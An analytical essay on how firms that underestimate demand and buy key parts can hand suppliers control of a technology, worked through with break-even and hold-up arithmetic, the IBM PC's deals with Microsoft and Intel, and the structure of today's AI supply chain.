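# How underestimated demand gives suppliers control of a technology: personal computers, smartphones, cloud and AI

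## The claim and the terms it needs

In 1980 IBM, the dominant maker of computers for large businesses, set out to build a personal computer. It bought the operating system from Microsoft, then a firm of about thirty people, and the processor from Intel. The machine sold far better than IBM's official forecast, and other manufacturers soon made copies that ran the same software. By the early 1990s Microsoft set the standard for personal computers, Intel's design remained central to the hardware, and IBM had lost control of both.

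Many people have drawn the same lesson from the episode. A company that expects a small market will often buy a key part instead of making it, and will sign away rights that seem to be worth little. If the market turns out to be large, the supplier of that part may end up setting the terms for everyone. The lesson is clearly relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), where many of the companies that train models buy or rent most of the technology those models depend on. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces the ties between thousands of organisations in the industry and notes that the firms holding scarce inputs such as computing power are in a position to set prices.

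In general form, the claim has four steps:

1. A company planning a new product underestimates how many people will want it.
2. Expected sales look too small to justify making every part, so the company buys one from a supplier. It also concedes rights over that part, such as the right to sell it to competitors, because at the forecast volume those rights look cheap.
3. The product sells well. Other firms design software, accessories and services to fit the part, and the part becomes the standard.
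4. The supplier can now set terms for the company that first bought the part and for that company's rivals.

The sequence can stop at any of these points. A company may underestimate demand but still make the part itself, or buy the part and keep the rights. The part may attract no software or accessories. Or several suppliers may offer the same thing, so none of them has much control.

The claim is disputed even for the personal computer. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012), in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, argue that people who fault IBM for buying its operating system and processor from outside are judging by hindsight. The personal computer industry already ran on specialised suppliers, and IBM's managers had less than a year to produce a design. On their account, IBM lost control later, after its senior managers took away the independence of the division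 that made the PC. Stratechery's 2024 essay *Intel's Death and Potential Revival* attributes the purchase to customers pressing for a personal computer while the project had low priority inside IBM. Low priority comes close to a low forecast, but a company with only a year to produce a design would buy in parts whatever size of market it expected. A firm can therefore concede rights without underestimating demand, and the PC case alone cannot settle whether a low forecast caused IBM to lose control.

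### Stack, complement and lock-in

A stack is the set of layers that make up a technology, each depending on the one below. In a personal computer, the operating system runs on the processor, and applications such as spreadsheets run on the operating system. Upstream means nearer the raw inputs, and downstream means nearer the final user. A processor maker is upstream of a computer maker, which is upstream of the office that buys the machine.

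Cen and colleagues represent the AI industry as a network in which one organisation is upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. The same company can therefore be upstream in one relationship and downstream in another. Sometimes the links form a loop, as when one company invests in a second, the second in a third, and the third in the first, and then none of them is clearly upstream of the others.

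A complement is a product that makes another product more valuable, as applications do for an operating system. Complements are the main reason a part becomes a standard. A programmer who writes a spreadsheet for one operating system uses functions that system supplies, and must rewrite the program to run it on another. Every new application therefore gives customers another reason to choose the operating system and stay with it. Processors benefit similarly. Stratechery points out that Intel's later chips kept the original PC processor's instruction set, so old programs still ran for anyone who stayed with Intel's design. Bresnahan and colleagues also count compatible hardware, programming tools, a new retail trade and magazines among the IBM PC's complements.

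A buyer is locked in when its switching costs, meaning whatever it must spend or lose to change supplier, exceed the gain from changing. Suppose a firm could save $20,000 by moving to a rival operating system but would spend $60,000 on retraining its staff and replacing its programs. The firm stays, and its present supplier can raise the bill by almost $40,000 before leaving becomes worthwhile. Economists call it hold-up when a supplier demands better terms after the buyer has invested in depending on it.

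That example concerns one buyer and its own past purchases, so it does not explain how a rival manufacturer that took no part in the original deal comes under the supplier's terms. The economics survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) explains this through network effects. A product has network effects when it becomes more useful to each customer as other people adopt it, either because customers want to deal with one another or because they want the same complements. When people choose one after another, the early choices constrain the later ones, and the whole group faces what Farrell and Klemperer call "collective switching costs". A new computer maker in 1985 was free to ignore Microsoft, but its customers wanted programs that ran on Microsoft's system, and few of them would have bought a machine that could not run them.

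Farrell and Klemperer add that lock-in is seldom absolute. Customers leave when the gain is large enough, or when a new kind of device forces everyone to rewrite their software anyway. Stratechery dates the end of Microsoft's and Intel's dominance to the launch of the iPhone in 2007, when battery life became the first priority and compatibility with old programs went from an asset to a burden.

### Bottleneck and control

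A bottleneck is a part that the whole product needs and for which buyers have no ready substitute. *Bottlenecks, Modules and Dynamic Architectural Capabilities* (Baldwin, 2014) describes how bottlenecks begin as important technical problems. Once somebody solves the problem, the owner of the solution can use property rights and the boundaries of the firm to earn continuing income from it. The rights in the second step of the claim matter so much because a buyer that pays a supplier to solve such a problem, but leaves the supplier with the rights, has funded a bottleneck that the supplier controls.

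Control is the power to set standards, prices or conditions that other firms in the stack must accept, and it comes in degrees. Bresnahan and colleagues describe two positions that IBM might have reached in personal computers. The weaker resembles Intel's, with large returns from controlling the hardware design but some competition from makers of compatible chips. The stronger resembles Microsoft's, where one company controls the standards for the whole industry and can tell makers of complementary products which way the technology will go.

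High profits are different from control, and IBM's later history is an example. IBM eventually adopted open standards, which outside firms can build to, even for its large business computers, and it made good money selling very expensive servers in a limited market. But its competitors could build to the same standards, so the profits gave IBM no power to decide what those competitors made or on what terms they sold it.

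Control and profit are easy to confuse because profit is much easier to measure. Jacobides and Tae (2015), in *Kingpins, Bottlenecks, and Value Dynamics Along a Sector*, study how value in the American computer industry shifts between segments such as computer assemblers, software firms and microprocessor makers. They measure a segment's share of that value by its stock-market capitalisation, which is a sensible gauge of where investors expect the money to go but doesn't measure whether anyone else has to accept the segment's terms. It can also miss control while a firm is still acquiring it. Farrell and Klemperer describe how sellers often charge very little at first to win the early customers whose choices will bind the rest. A supplier on its way to control may therefore look like a cheap and rather unimportant vendor, which is roughly how it looks to the buyer in the second step.

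### Who misjudged the market

Either side of a deal, or both, can get the market wrong, and the results are quite different in each case. People who tell the IBM story tend to put the whole mistake on IBM.

Suppose the right to sell a part to other manufacturers will bring in $5 for every machine they make. A company that expects them to make 200,000 machines will value the right at $1 million. If they make 3 million instead, the right was worth $15 million.

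When only the buyer underestimates demand, the supplier can get something worth $15 million for anything above $1 million. It will cut the price of the part in exchange, and the buyer will think it got a good deal.

When only the supplier underestimates demand, the supplier loses. It may refuse the work or give up rights it should have kept, and the buyer goes elsewhere. The usual example is Intel's refusal to make the iPhone's processor, though the explanation is disputed. Paul Otellini, Intel's chief executive at the time, said he turned the contract down over price. Tony Fadell, who led the creation of the iPhone's hardware, told Stratechery that the real problem was Intel's neglect of power efficiency, which would make the lost contract a failure of engineering priorities rather than forecasting.

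When both sides underestimate demand, they value the right at about $1 million and neither bargains hard over it. The right probably stays with whoever held it before. For a part the supplier already sells, that is the supplier, which then gains control without either side having planned it.

These differences affect who pays. Farrell and Klemperer observe that when contracts cannot fix future prices, a buyer may reasonably accept later hold-up in return for compensation in advance. A buyer that underestimates the market asks for too little compensation, and if both sides underestimate it, compensation hardly comes up. Later customers are even worse off. Sellers compete for early buyers because they influence the others, so early buyers get the bargains and locked-in latecomers pay more. A company in IBM's position could therefore negotiate well for itself and still leave the rest of its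 industry paying higher prices.

Underestimating demand for the personal computer seems to have been mostly a shared error. According to Bresnahan and colleagues, few people at the time forecast how fast the PC would grow. But they also report that the managers of IBM's PC group believed the market was large and did not dare tell their superiors. The managers deliberately kept the official forecast no higher than the number of IBM's installations worldwide, just over 200,000, and the first models eventually sold several million. IBM's official forecast was therefore too low and its senior managers generally underestimated the market, but it is less clear that the people who designed the machine and chose its parts did too.

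Better forecasting would help a buyer that alone underestimates demand, but it would do little if the whole industry does. In that case, the buyer needs contract terms that still work if the market turns out ten times larger than expected. The supplier may end up in control either way, so the outcome doesn't show which situation applied. Telling them apart requires evidence of what each side expected when it signed, and that evidence is often thin.

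### The AI stack

The bottom layer of the AI stack is the machines that make chips, and their best-known supplier is the Dutch company ASML. Nvidia and AMD design the processors that do most AI computing, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Memory chips beside the processors supply them with data. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, install this hardware in data centres and rent out computing capacity. Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral use the capacity to train general-purpose models, then sell access to them. Application firms, at the top of the stack, build products on the models for offices, hospitals and households.

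In practice, a company can work in more than one layer. Google trains models and also runs a cloud business. Cen and colleagues record that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service, so Microsoft was downstream of OpenAI and upstream of ByteDance. Their records come from more than 13,000 public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026. Coverage is best for the large model developers, because the search started from 36 of them, and private deals are missing.

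Governments care who controls each layer partly for the same reasons any customer would. A few firms that control a layer can decide who gets access and on what terms, and a failure at one of them can spread to everyone downstream. Governments also worry more than private customers do about where the firms are located. According to Stratechery in 2024, American companies design the chips and deploy most of the AI, a Taiwanese company manufactures the chips, and factories in China and elsewhere in Asia make many of the other components. A government may therefore have authority over the firms in one layer but none over those in the next.

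Two entries in the data of Cen and colleagues show how far that authority can reach. In late 2025, ByteDance planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia's chips during 2026 if Nvidia got official permission to sell its H200 processor in China. Britain acted much further downstream. In October 2025, its competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search. The designation lets the regulator impose stricter rules and covers the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its results.

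Public bodies also buy AI for their own use. A ministry that builds a service on one company's model has to agree terms before it knows how heavily it will rely on that model. IBM was in much the same position in 1980.

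## Why a low forecast favours buying over building

A company deciding whether to make or buy a part usually starts by comparing the cost of each at the volume it expects to sell. Making the part takes money up front for engineers, tools and testing, however many units the company sells. Buying takes very little up front but costs more per unit. So the fewer units a company expects to sell, the better buying looks.

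### The break-even volume

Call the fixed cost of developing the part F, the buyer's own cost of making each unit c, the supplier's price per unit p, and the number of units Q. Building then costs F + cQ in total and buying costs pQ. The two are equal when pQ = F + cQ, which gives the break-even volume:

Q* = F / (p − c)

Building is cheaper than buying only above the break-even volume, Q*. Business courses teach the formula with exercises like the one in eCampusOntario's *Break-Even Analysis*, where a company can make a product for $160,000 a year plus $100 a unit, or buy it for $150 a unit. The break-even volume is 3,200 units a year, so if the company expects to sell 1,000, it should buy.

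Suppose a computer maker would spend $50 million developing a part and $10 making each unit, while a supplier offers the part at $40. Building saves $30 a unit, so it breaks even at about 1.67 million units. The company forecasts sales of 200,000 but might sell 5 million. In the last row of the table, the supplier raises its price to $60 after delivering the first 200,000 units.

| | 200,000 units | 5 million units |
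|---|---|---|
| Build | $52m | $100m |
| Buy at $40 throughout | $8m | $200m |
| Buy at $40, then at $60 | $8m | $296m |

At the forecast volume, buying costs less than a sixth as much as building. At 5 million units, buying costs twice as much as building, or about three times as much with the price rise.

Like a low forecast, a low introductory price favours buying over building. If the supplier had offered the part at $20, the break-even volume would have been 5 million units, and a company that correctly forecast sales of 4 million would still have bought. Farrell and Klemperer observe that sellers often charge very little to win early customers, so forecasting errors alone may not explain why companies buy. A buyer can forecast demand correctly and still sign, because it has compared its own costs with a price that the supplier doesn't intend to keep.

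### When buying is still the better bet

The company had to decide whether to build the part before it knew if the market would be large or small, and building would have wasted a lot of money in the small one. The $296 million is therefore not enough reason to conclude that it should have built the part.

If the market is small, buying costs $44 million less than building ($8 million against $52 million). If the market is large and the price rises, buying costs $196 million more ($296 million against $100 million). Let q be the chance of a large market. The expected costs are equal when 44(1 − q) = 196q, so q = 44/240, or about 18%. Below that, buying has the lower expected cost, even though the company knows about the price rise in advance.

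At a 10% chance of the large market, for example, the expected cost is $36.8 million for buying and $56.8 million for building. Buying is a good decision at those odds, though it will look terrible if the large market appears.

A low forecast therefore hurts the company only when the true chance is above the threshold and the company thinks it is below. Suppose the true chance is 30% and the company believes it is 5%. It buys, at an expected cost of $94.4 million, when building would have cost an expected $66.4 million, so the bad forecast costs it $28 million on average. If the contract had held the supplier's price at $40, though, the expected cost of buying would have been $65.6 million, slightly less than building, so the company's real mistake was signing a contract that let the price rise.

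### What a contract option is worth

A price cap at $40 would save the buyer $20 on each of 4.8 million units in the large market, or $96 million. If that market has a 10% chance of emerging, the cap's expected value is about $9.6 million.

A buy-out right could be worth more. Suppose the contract lets the buyer pay $50 million at any time for the right to make the part itself. In the large market, the buyer would pay $8 million for the first 200,000 units, $50 million for the right and $48 million to make the rest, for a total of $106 million instead of $296 million. At a 10% chance of a large market, the right is worth $19 million, provided the buyer can make the part for $10.

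The value of a second source, another firm licensed to make the same part, depends on how hard the two suppliers compete. If competition only holds the price at $40, the licence saves the buyer as much as the price cap. Unlike the cap, a second source also protects the buyer if the original supplier runs short or stops deliveries.

If a company plans around a single figure of 200,000 units, its plan includes no price rise, so the cap, the buy-out right and the second source all seem worthless. Their value becomes visible only if the plan includes a chance, even a small one, that the forecast is badly wrong.

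The supplier may charge for these rights. If it also sees a 10% chance of the large market, it loses $9.6 million in expectation by granting the cap and will want about that much for it. That is more than the $8 million the buyer expects to spend on the part altogether, so the buyer's finance department would probably refuse. If the supplier puts the chance at only 2%, it should accept anything above about $1.9 million, and both sides can gain from a deal.

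A buyer can also offer a supplier a purchase commitment instead of cash. The economist David Teece describes how Apple got Canon to supply subsystems for the LaserWriter printer by contracting to pay for a set number of them, so that Apple carried much of the financial risk. But a company with a low forecast would find this hard to offer, because guaranteeing a large volume means betting on a market it doesn't expect.

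A careful buyer might reasonably leave out the cap if the only risk were a $20 price rise. The rise comes only if the product is a great success, when the buyer can probably afford another $20 a machine, and insurance makes most sense for losses that arrive when money is short. The stronger reasons to want protection are that the supplier may be able to raise the price by much more than $20, and that its power may extend beyond price.

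### Hold-up

The supplier in the example can raise its price to $60 only if the buyer is locked in. With 4.8 million units still to come, the buyer could develop its own part for $50 million and make those units for $48 million, a total of $98 million. Buying them from the supplier at $60 each would cost $288 million. The buyer would therefore stay only if switching cost at least another $190 million, perhaps because existing software won't run on the new part or because a redesign would keep the product off the market for a year. If switching added no extra cost, developing its own part would be cheaper for the buyer even if the supplier charged only $21.

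According to *The holdup game* (2020), the modern use of the term "hold-up" probably goes back to the economist Victor Goldberg. In 1976, Goldberg described a firm that has several possible suppliers before it chooses a site for its plant, but whose supplier is afterwards "isolated to some degree from competition".

Oliver Williamson, who won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on why firms make some things and buy others, built a general theory around this change. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) explains that some investments are hard to move to another use or partner without losing value. A buyer may start with many bidders, but once it and its supplier have made such investments, it depends on that supplier. Some of this dependence develops later, as the people doing the work learn things that a newcomer would have to learn again. Williamson advises buying through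 ordinary contracts when the investments are generic, and leaning towards ownership as they become more specific and the risk of large surprises grows. No contract can cover everything, so the surprises that matter are those outside the range anybody planned for, such as a market 25 times the forecast.

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives a numerical example of the problem. A printer installs a press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The printer just breaks even, because running the press costs $1,500 a day and the investment in it comes to $4,000 a day. Once the press is installed, the publisher can push the price down almost to $3,500 a day, because that is all the next-best customer would pay. The printer therefore risks losing almost $2,000 a day.

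In that example the buyer squeezes the supplier, but the printer can also squeeze the publisher by claiming breakdowns or threatening to pull out when no other press is available. Klein and colleagues use this to explain why newspaper publishers generally owned their presses while book publishers generally did not. A newspaper has to come out the next day, so it needs a press nearby. Books are less urgent, so printers all over the United States can bid to print them. The difference in ownership depends on how quickly each publisher could replace its printer, and very little on how many printers there are.

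Klein and colleagues also explain that suppliers mostly behave because they want the next order. The courts offer less protection because they are slow. Nearly three years after Westinghouse cancelled its contracts to supply uranium, some of its customers' lawsuits were still unresolved, and customers who had settled had accepted much less than the contracts promised. The prospect of future orders restrains a supplier as long as those orders are worth more than a one-time squeeze. In the computer maker's case, success weakens that restraint because the squeeze is worth much more at 5 million units than at 200,000, and the supplier may by then have plenty of other customers.

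The most famous supposed case of hold-up began with an underestimate of demand. In 1919 General Motors signed a ten-year contract to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body at cost plus 17.6%. Demand for cars then rose sharply, and customers switched from open cars to closed ones. Klein and colleagues report that General Motors came to think the price was too high, because Fisher was making many more bodies per unit of capital while the mark-up stayed the same. They also report that Fisher refused to build its plants next to General Motors' plants. General Motors bought the rest of Fisher in 1926.

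Several economists have since rejected most of this account. *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (Coase, 2000) found that Fisher's plants were not far from the assembly plants and that there was no evidence of a hold-up. General Motors had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919, so it wasn't dealing with an independent supplier. *The Fable of Fisher Body* (Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber, 2000) describes the relationship before the merger as one of trust. In *Fisher-General Motors and the Nature of the Firm* (2000), Klein defended the hold-up account, saying that the contract worked for more than five years and broke down when demand unexpectedly surged. But in *Asset Specificity and Holdups* (2009), he accepted that all the body plants Fisher built in 1922–24 stood beside General Motors' assembly plants, and argued instead that Fisher could have threatened not to build them.

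Coase seems to have the stronger case on the facts. He also offers the counterexample of A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee company that made car frames mainly for General Motors, on equipment largely specific to General Motors' cars. The two companies got along for decades without merging. Businessmen told Coase in the 1930s that contracts could usually deal with the risk. For instance, a customer could buy the specialised equipment and leave it in the supplier's plant.

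Hold-up is still a real risk. Williamson reports that by 2006 researchers had run more than 800 tests of the theory, and that the results broadly supported it. But the theory predicts which activities firms will bring in-house, so the tests are better evidence that firms guard against hold-up than that it happens often.

The Fisher contract does show how hard it is to write a price clause for a market of unknown size. A mark-up that was fair in 1919 could become generous to Fisher once volumes rose. Similarly, the computer maker's $40 cap would be useless if larger volumes cut the supplier's costs and the fair price fell to $15. A buy-out right or a second source would protect the buyer better, because neither depends on guessing the right price in advance.

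### Who profits from an innovation

Hold-up explains how a supplier can extract better terms from its own customer, while Teece's work explains how a supplier can end up taking the profit from a whole industry. His 1986 paper on profiting from innovation is the standard reference, and his *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* sets out a revised version of the argument.

"Profiting from Technological Innovation" (Teece, 1986) starts from the puzzle that inventors often lose out. The British firm EMI introduced the CAT scanner to the United States in 1973. Within six years it had lost the market lead, and by the eighth it had left the business. Hospitals needed training and servicing, which EMI didn't have the staff to provide. General Electric and a smaller firm, Technicare, had the staff and could copy the scanner.

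Teece explains such cases with three factors. The first is how easily others can copy the innovation, given its technology and the available legal protection. The second is whether the industry has settled on a dominant design, the version of the product that everyone then builds. The third is the innovator's need for complementary assets to sell its product, such as manufacturing, distribution, servicing or software. Some of these assets are generic and easy to buy. Others are specialised to the innovation, and their owners can become bottlenecks.

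Teece considers contracting fine when the innovation is well protected and many firms can supply the complementary asset, because the innovator can then replace a partner who misbehaves. Contracting becomes dangerous when the product is easy to copy and the asset is specialised and scarce, because the asset's owner can then take profits from the innovator and the imitators alike. An innovator that contracts for something it should have built may find it has "nurtured an imitator better able to serve the market".

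The computer maker in the example could easily be in that position. If rivals can copy its machine but every maker has to buy one part from the same supplier, competition pushes down the computer makers' prices while the supplier keeps its margin on every part it sells.

Teece argues that specialised assets don't matter much before an industry settles on a dominant design, because volumes are small and firms compete on design. They become critical once a design wins and volumes rise. A company usually chooses its suppliers in the early period, so it is most likely to sign away rights to a part when the part looks least important, even if its forecast for the next couple of years is accurate.

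However, Teece's framework covers who profits from an innovation and leaves out control. He counted the IBM PC as a success. He knew that makers of compatible machines were cutting into IBM's sales, but thought IBM must have earned an attractive return on its investment, and on the figures of the time he was probably right.

### Depending on a supplier for capacity or for knowledge

Two buyers can purchase the same part on the same terms but depend on the supplier in very different ways. Fine and Whitney (1996), in *Is the Make-Buy Decision Process a Core Competence?*, distinguish between depending on a supplier for capacity and depending on it for knowledge. In the first case the buyer could make the part but prefers to use its money, space or managers elsewhere, while in the second it doesn't know how to make the part.

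Toyota made some parts itself and bought others. It designed and made nearly all its engines. It designed all its transmissions but had outside firms make 70% of them. It relied on suppliers to both design and make its electronics, though by the mid-1990s it seemed to be building up its own skills as electronics became more important to the car.

Fine and Whitney also describe an American car company that made half shafts, which connect the transmission to the wheels, for itself and for American and Japanese competitors. The American customer specified basic requirements such as torque. The Japanese customer also required the design to pass detailed tests. When a design failed, the customer's engineers led the supplier to an answer they already knew, because they made similar shafts themselves. Only the Japanese customer could therefore have stopped buying the part and made it itself.

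The risk of depending on a supplier also varies with how easily the part can be separated from the rest of the product. Fine and Whitney think it is safest to outsource a part that the buyer knows how to make and that has simple connections to everything else. The worst case is a part that the buyer doesn't understand and that is closely tied to the rest of the design. If the buyer doesn't understand the part but can separate it easily, they see a trap. The buyer gets little warning because everything works, but the suppliers know as much as the buyer and can get the same components. Fine and Whitney's example is American consumer electronics firms, which began by sending circuit board assembly to Japan after the Second World War. Japanese firms used what they learned to move into components and then whole products, and eventually replaced their customers.

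Fine and Whitney call their views somewhat speculative and based on anecdotes, and their matrix of risks is more a way of sorting cases than a tested result. But the distinction fits the arithmetic well. The buy-out right in the example was worth $19 million to a company that could make the part for $10 a unit, though it might be worth nothing to a company with nobody left who understands the part. Keeping a few engineers who could take over production looks like a pointless expense at 200,000 units, so a low forecast gives managers a strong reason to cut it.

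### What the formula leaves out

The break-even calculation does not include the cost of delay. Suppose building the part would delay the product by a year, and the company would lose 100,000 sales with a margin of $200 each. Adding that $20 million to the fixed cost raises the break-even volume from 1.67 million units to 2.33 million. Teece notes that an innovator often cannot build everything it would like to own before imitators arrive.

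A company that builds also has to earn its money back before its investment becomes obsolete. *Industry Clockspeed and Competency Chain Design* (Fine, 1996) compares Intel, which spent about a billion dollars on a chip plant and expected it to be essentially obsolete in four years, with Ford, which ran very productive plants that were 20 years old. To reach 1.67 million units, the computer maker would have to sell about 417,000 a year if the part lasted four years, and about 83,000 a year if it lasted twenty. Buying can therefore make sense in a fast-moving industry at annual volumes that would justify building in a slow one.

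Skilled engineers are scarce as well. Those who would develop the part are probably the company's best, and the $50 million doesn't include the value of the work they would otherwise have done. Teece lists semiconductors, displays, disk drives, networking and keyboards among the things a maker of personal computers needed to understand, and says no company could keep up with all of them. A company new to making a part may also have higher costs than expected. If the computer maker's unit cost were $25 instead of $10, the break-even volume would double to 3.33 million.

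A company that assumes a large market and builds everything risks overestimating demand instead. If it forecasts 5 million sales, builds the part and sells 200,000, it has spent $44 million more than it needed to. In practice the loss could be larger, because it would also have built a factory for 5 million units. Electronics makers have made that kind of mistake more than once.

Q counts only the units that the buyer will use. For control, the most important thing this leaves out is the supplier's business with the buyer's rivals. If rivals can buy the same part and take a million sales that would have earned the computer maker $100 each, the computer maker loses $100 million, as much as the whole extra cost of buying 5 million parts at $40 instead of making them. Fine and Whitney point out that a supplier may also repackage knowledge that one customer paid for and provide it to others.

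Insisting on an exclusive deal could leave the buyer in control of a much smaller market, because the market may reach 5 million units partly through many firms using the same part and complements building up around it. Teece thought IBM had gained from making technical information public because outside firms then produced software that IBM would otherwise have had to write itself. The buyer therefore has to put a value on exclusive rights without knowing how far they would shrink the market, which the break-even formula doesn't estimate.

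## The IBM PC: how IBM's suppliers came to control the standard

IBM had been making small computers for years before 1980, and its trouble with them largely explains why it bought so much of the PC from other companies. The 5100, a single-user machine for scientists and engineers, started at $9,000. Engineers at IBM's laboratory in Boca Raton, Florida, began work on a cheaper machine, the DataMaster, in 1978 and still hadn't finished it two years later. David Bradley (1990), who wrote control software for both the DataMaster and the PC, recalls that IBM lost nearly a year making the DataMaster's version of the BASIC programming language match the one on a larger IBM computer.

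Meanwhile, IBM's customers were buying small computers from Apple. Jack Sams, who later found the PC's software, recalls in PBS's *The Television Program Transcripts* that these machines were turning up in their engineering departments to do jobs the mainframe couldn't.

### One year to build a computer

In July 1980 Bill Lowe, an IBM executive at Boca Raton, told the company's top managers that its culture kept it from producing a personal computer. According to *The IBM PC, Part 1* (2026), he proposed putting IBM's name on a machine made by a company such as Apple or Atari. An internal study had found that if IBM bought the parts through its normal channels, they alone would cost more than the computer's target retail price. Frank Cary, the chief executive, refused to sell another company's machine. In a documentary quoted by IT Pro's *The true story behind the IBM Personal Computer* (2021),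 Lowe says that Cary expected any new product to take IBM four years and 300 people, and that he promised Cary a product in one year.

Cary let the group report directly to him and ignore IBM's factories, sales force and review procedures. Any manager who objected had to travel to headquarters immediately, perhaps the next day, to defend the objection. Bresnahan and colleagues report that nobody did so in the following year.

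Lowe soon moved to another job, and Don Estridge took over. The group bought disk drives from Tandon, power supplies from Zenith and printers from Epson. According to Bradley, the engineers needed a processor that could address more than 64 kilobytes of memory, was available in quantity immediately, was familiar to them and already had software. Intel's 8088 met all these conditions. The DataMaster used an earlier Intel chip, and Microsoft had already adapted its BASIC to the new design.

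Maher (2012) thinks IBM passed over Intel's more powerful 8086 partly because a faster PC might have taken sales from IBM's larger computers (*The IBM PC, Part 3*). Bradley denied this in a 2021 interview with Henner Thomsen of the German podcast *Stay Forever*. He said the reason was cost, because a machine built with the 8088 could use less memory and fewer chips.

IBM would probably have made all the same choices with a higher forecast. If it had expected to sell 5 million PCs, it might have wanted its own processor, but it could not have had one ready by August 1981.

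### A forecast nobody on the project believed

IBM's official forecast of just over 200,000 machines was strangely low even for 1980. IT Pro reports that Tandy, the leading American maker of small computers, sold almost 300,000 that year alone.

Accounts differ on how IBM arrived at the figure. In Lowe's memoir, on which Bresnahan and colleagues rely, the project's managers kept it low themselves. In *The IBM PC, Part 1*, the team openly estimated a million sales in three years and the corporate planners cut the target to 200,000. Either way, the people running the project expected far more sales than the company planned for. But if the planners cut the number, headquarters rejected a good forecast, since the PC did sell about a million in three years. That would be a worse mistake than never receiving one. Bradley, one of the engineers, remembers an estimate of 250,000 over five years and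 admits that he and his colleagues didn't appreciate the machine's potential either.

IBM's low forecast limited supply. Customers ordered 40,000 PCs on the day IBM announced the machine, but IBM sold only 13,000 by the end of 1981. It sold another 156,000 in 1982, reaching most of the forecast total in about fifteen months.

It is harder to show that the forecast shaped the contracts. IBM's top managers did care about who set the standards. According to Bresnahan and colleagues, one argument IBM considered in 1980 was that its customers might soon ask it to build products around other companies' standards, and that the revenue would then go elsewhere, as it had with minicomputers, unless IBM acted. IBM therefore entered the business partly to control the standard, but within four months it had signed a contract that made this much harder.

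### CP/M and its copy

The leading operating system for small business computers was CP/M, which Gary Kildall's company, Digital Research, owned. Sams wanted to buy all the PC's software from Microsoft, whose BASIC was on most small computers, and he assumed that Microsoft also owned CP/M. Bill Gates, who ran Microsoft, told him it didn't and arranged for him to visit Digital Research in California on 22 August 1980.

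The meeting is famous because the two sides tell incompatible stories about it. In Maher's *The IBM PC, Part 2* (2012), Sams recalls that Kildall had gone flying and that his wife Dorothy, who handled the company's business, took until three in the afternoon to sign a secrecy agreement. Kildall said he was flying home from a business trip, got back that afternoon and shook hands on a deal. Witnesses support parts of both versions.

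The terms probably mattered more than the missed appointment. According to IT Pro, IBM offered to buy CP/M outright for $250,000, but Kildall wanted his usual $10 a copy. IBM's offer equaled his royalties on 25,000 copies. Even at IBM's low forecast, he could have earned $2 million in royalties if every buyer had taken CP/M. If the figures are right, IBM did try to own the PC's operating system, but at a price that made sense for Kildall only if the machine sold badly.

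IBM's reputation made its talks with Digital Research harder. Bresnahan and colleagues report that Kildall worried about giving away proprietary knowledge. Bradley heard from colleagues that Sams's group was the fourth from IBM to visit Digital Research, and that all four had brought secrecy agreements and hoped to learn a lot while offering little.

Sams went back to Microsoft. Gates knew of another operating system, written by Tim Paterson at a small firm called Seattle Computer Products. It ran on the same family of Intel chips that IBM had chosen, and Paterson had copied its functions one by one from the CP/M reference manual so that programmers could easily move their software across. Gates asked whether IBM or Microsoft should acquire it. Sams told him Microsoft should, and later explained, "We wanted this to be their problem."

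Microsoft paid Seattle Computer Products $25,000 for the right to supply the system to one unnamed customer. In July 1981, two weeks before IBM announced the PC, Microsoft paid another $50,000 to own the software outright. Seattle Computer Products' owner was short of cash and had just lost Paterson to Microsoft. Maher reports that by 1991 the system was earning Microsoft more than $200 million a year.

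The two payments total $75,000, less than 40 cents for each machine in IBM's official forecast. The rights were cheap at any volume, so the break-even volume cannot explain why IBM let Microsoft own the operating system. The software needed a lot of work, and IBM paid Microsoft $700,000 up front to prepare all the programs it had ordered, but IBM could have paid for that work and kept the rights. Sams seems mainly to have wanted somebody else to be responsible for the software. IT Pro reports that he had spent months struggling with the DataMaster's BASIC and didn't want to go through it again.

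There may also have been a legal advantage. Kildall threatened to sue because he believed Paterson had stolen his code, and IBM settled the dispute by agreeing to sell a new version of CP/M for the PC.

### What IBM signed

Microsoft and IBM signed their contract on 6 November 1980, but accounts of the payment conflict. Maher writes that Gates insisted on a royalty for every copy. IT Pro, *The IBM PC, Part 1* and Gates himself, in an interview with the Academy of Achievement, report a flat fee. Retail prices also point to a flat fee. IBM sold its version of the system, PC-DOS, for $40. CP/M arrived about six months after the PC and cost $240 because Digital Research demanded a royalty on each copy, though some historians think IBM set the high price to make CP/M fail. Gates negotiated the contract and had no obvious reason to misremember this part of it, so the flat fee is more likely.

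The accounts agree that Microsoft could license the operating system to other companies. Gates adds that the contract stopped IBM from doing so, so anyone who built a compatible computer would have to license it from Microsoft.

If the fee was flat, IBM got an excellent price. It paid nothing extra for its millionth copy, so the contract fully protected it from the price rises that buyers usually fear. But IBM gave up control over whether its competitors could have the same software, and on what terms.

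Microsoft's deal with IBM looks odd unless Microsoft expected those competitors to exist. With a flat fee, it would earn the same from IBM whether IBM sold 200,000 machines or 20 million, so its growth had to come from other manufacturers. Gates told the Academy of Achievement that he believed personal computers would be "hyper-popular" and wanted much of the benefit to go to Microsoft. He was describing his own foresight after he had succeeded, so his account deserves some suspicion, but it fits the terms of the deal. He also had good reason to expect imitators. In the documentary that IT Pro quotes, he explains that other companies had eventually built machines compatible with IBM's mainframes, and he hoped the same would happen with the PC.

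IBM's engineers might have drawn the same conclusion from the copies of earlier small computers. Bradley told Thomsen that they should have expected clones, as people called the compatible machines, but that this would have meant assuming the PC would change the world, and "we were just hoping for a successful one". The value of Microsoft's rights therefore depended most on the sales of IBM's competitors, which IBM seems not to have forecast.

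IBM took more care with Intel. It wanted a second supplier for the processor, and in 1982 Intel licensed AMD, another American chip maker, to manufacture it. At the end of that year IBM agreed to buy 12% of Intel for $250 million, and it later increased its holding. IBM also had the right to manufacture the 286, which Intel introduced in 1982 and IBM used in its 1984 PC/AT.

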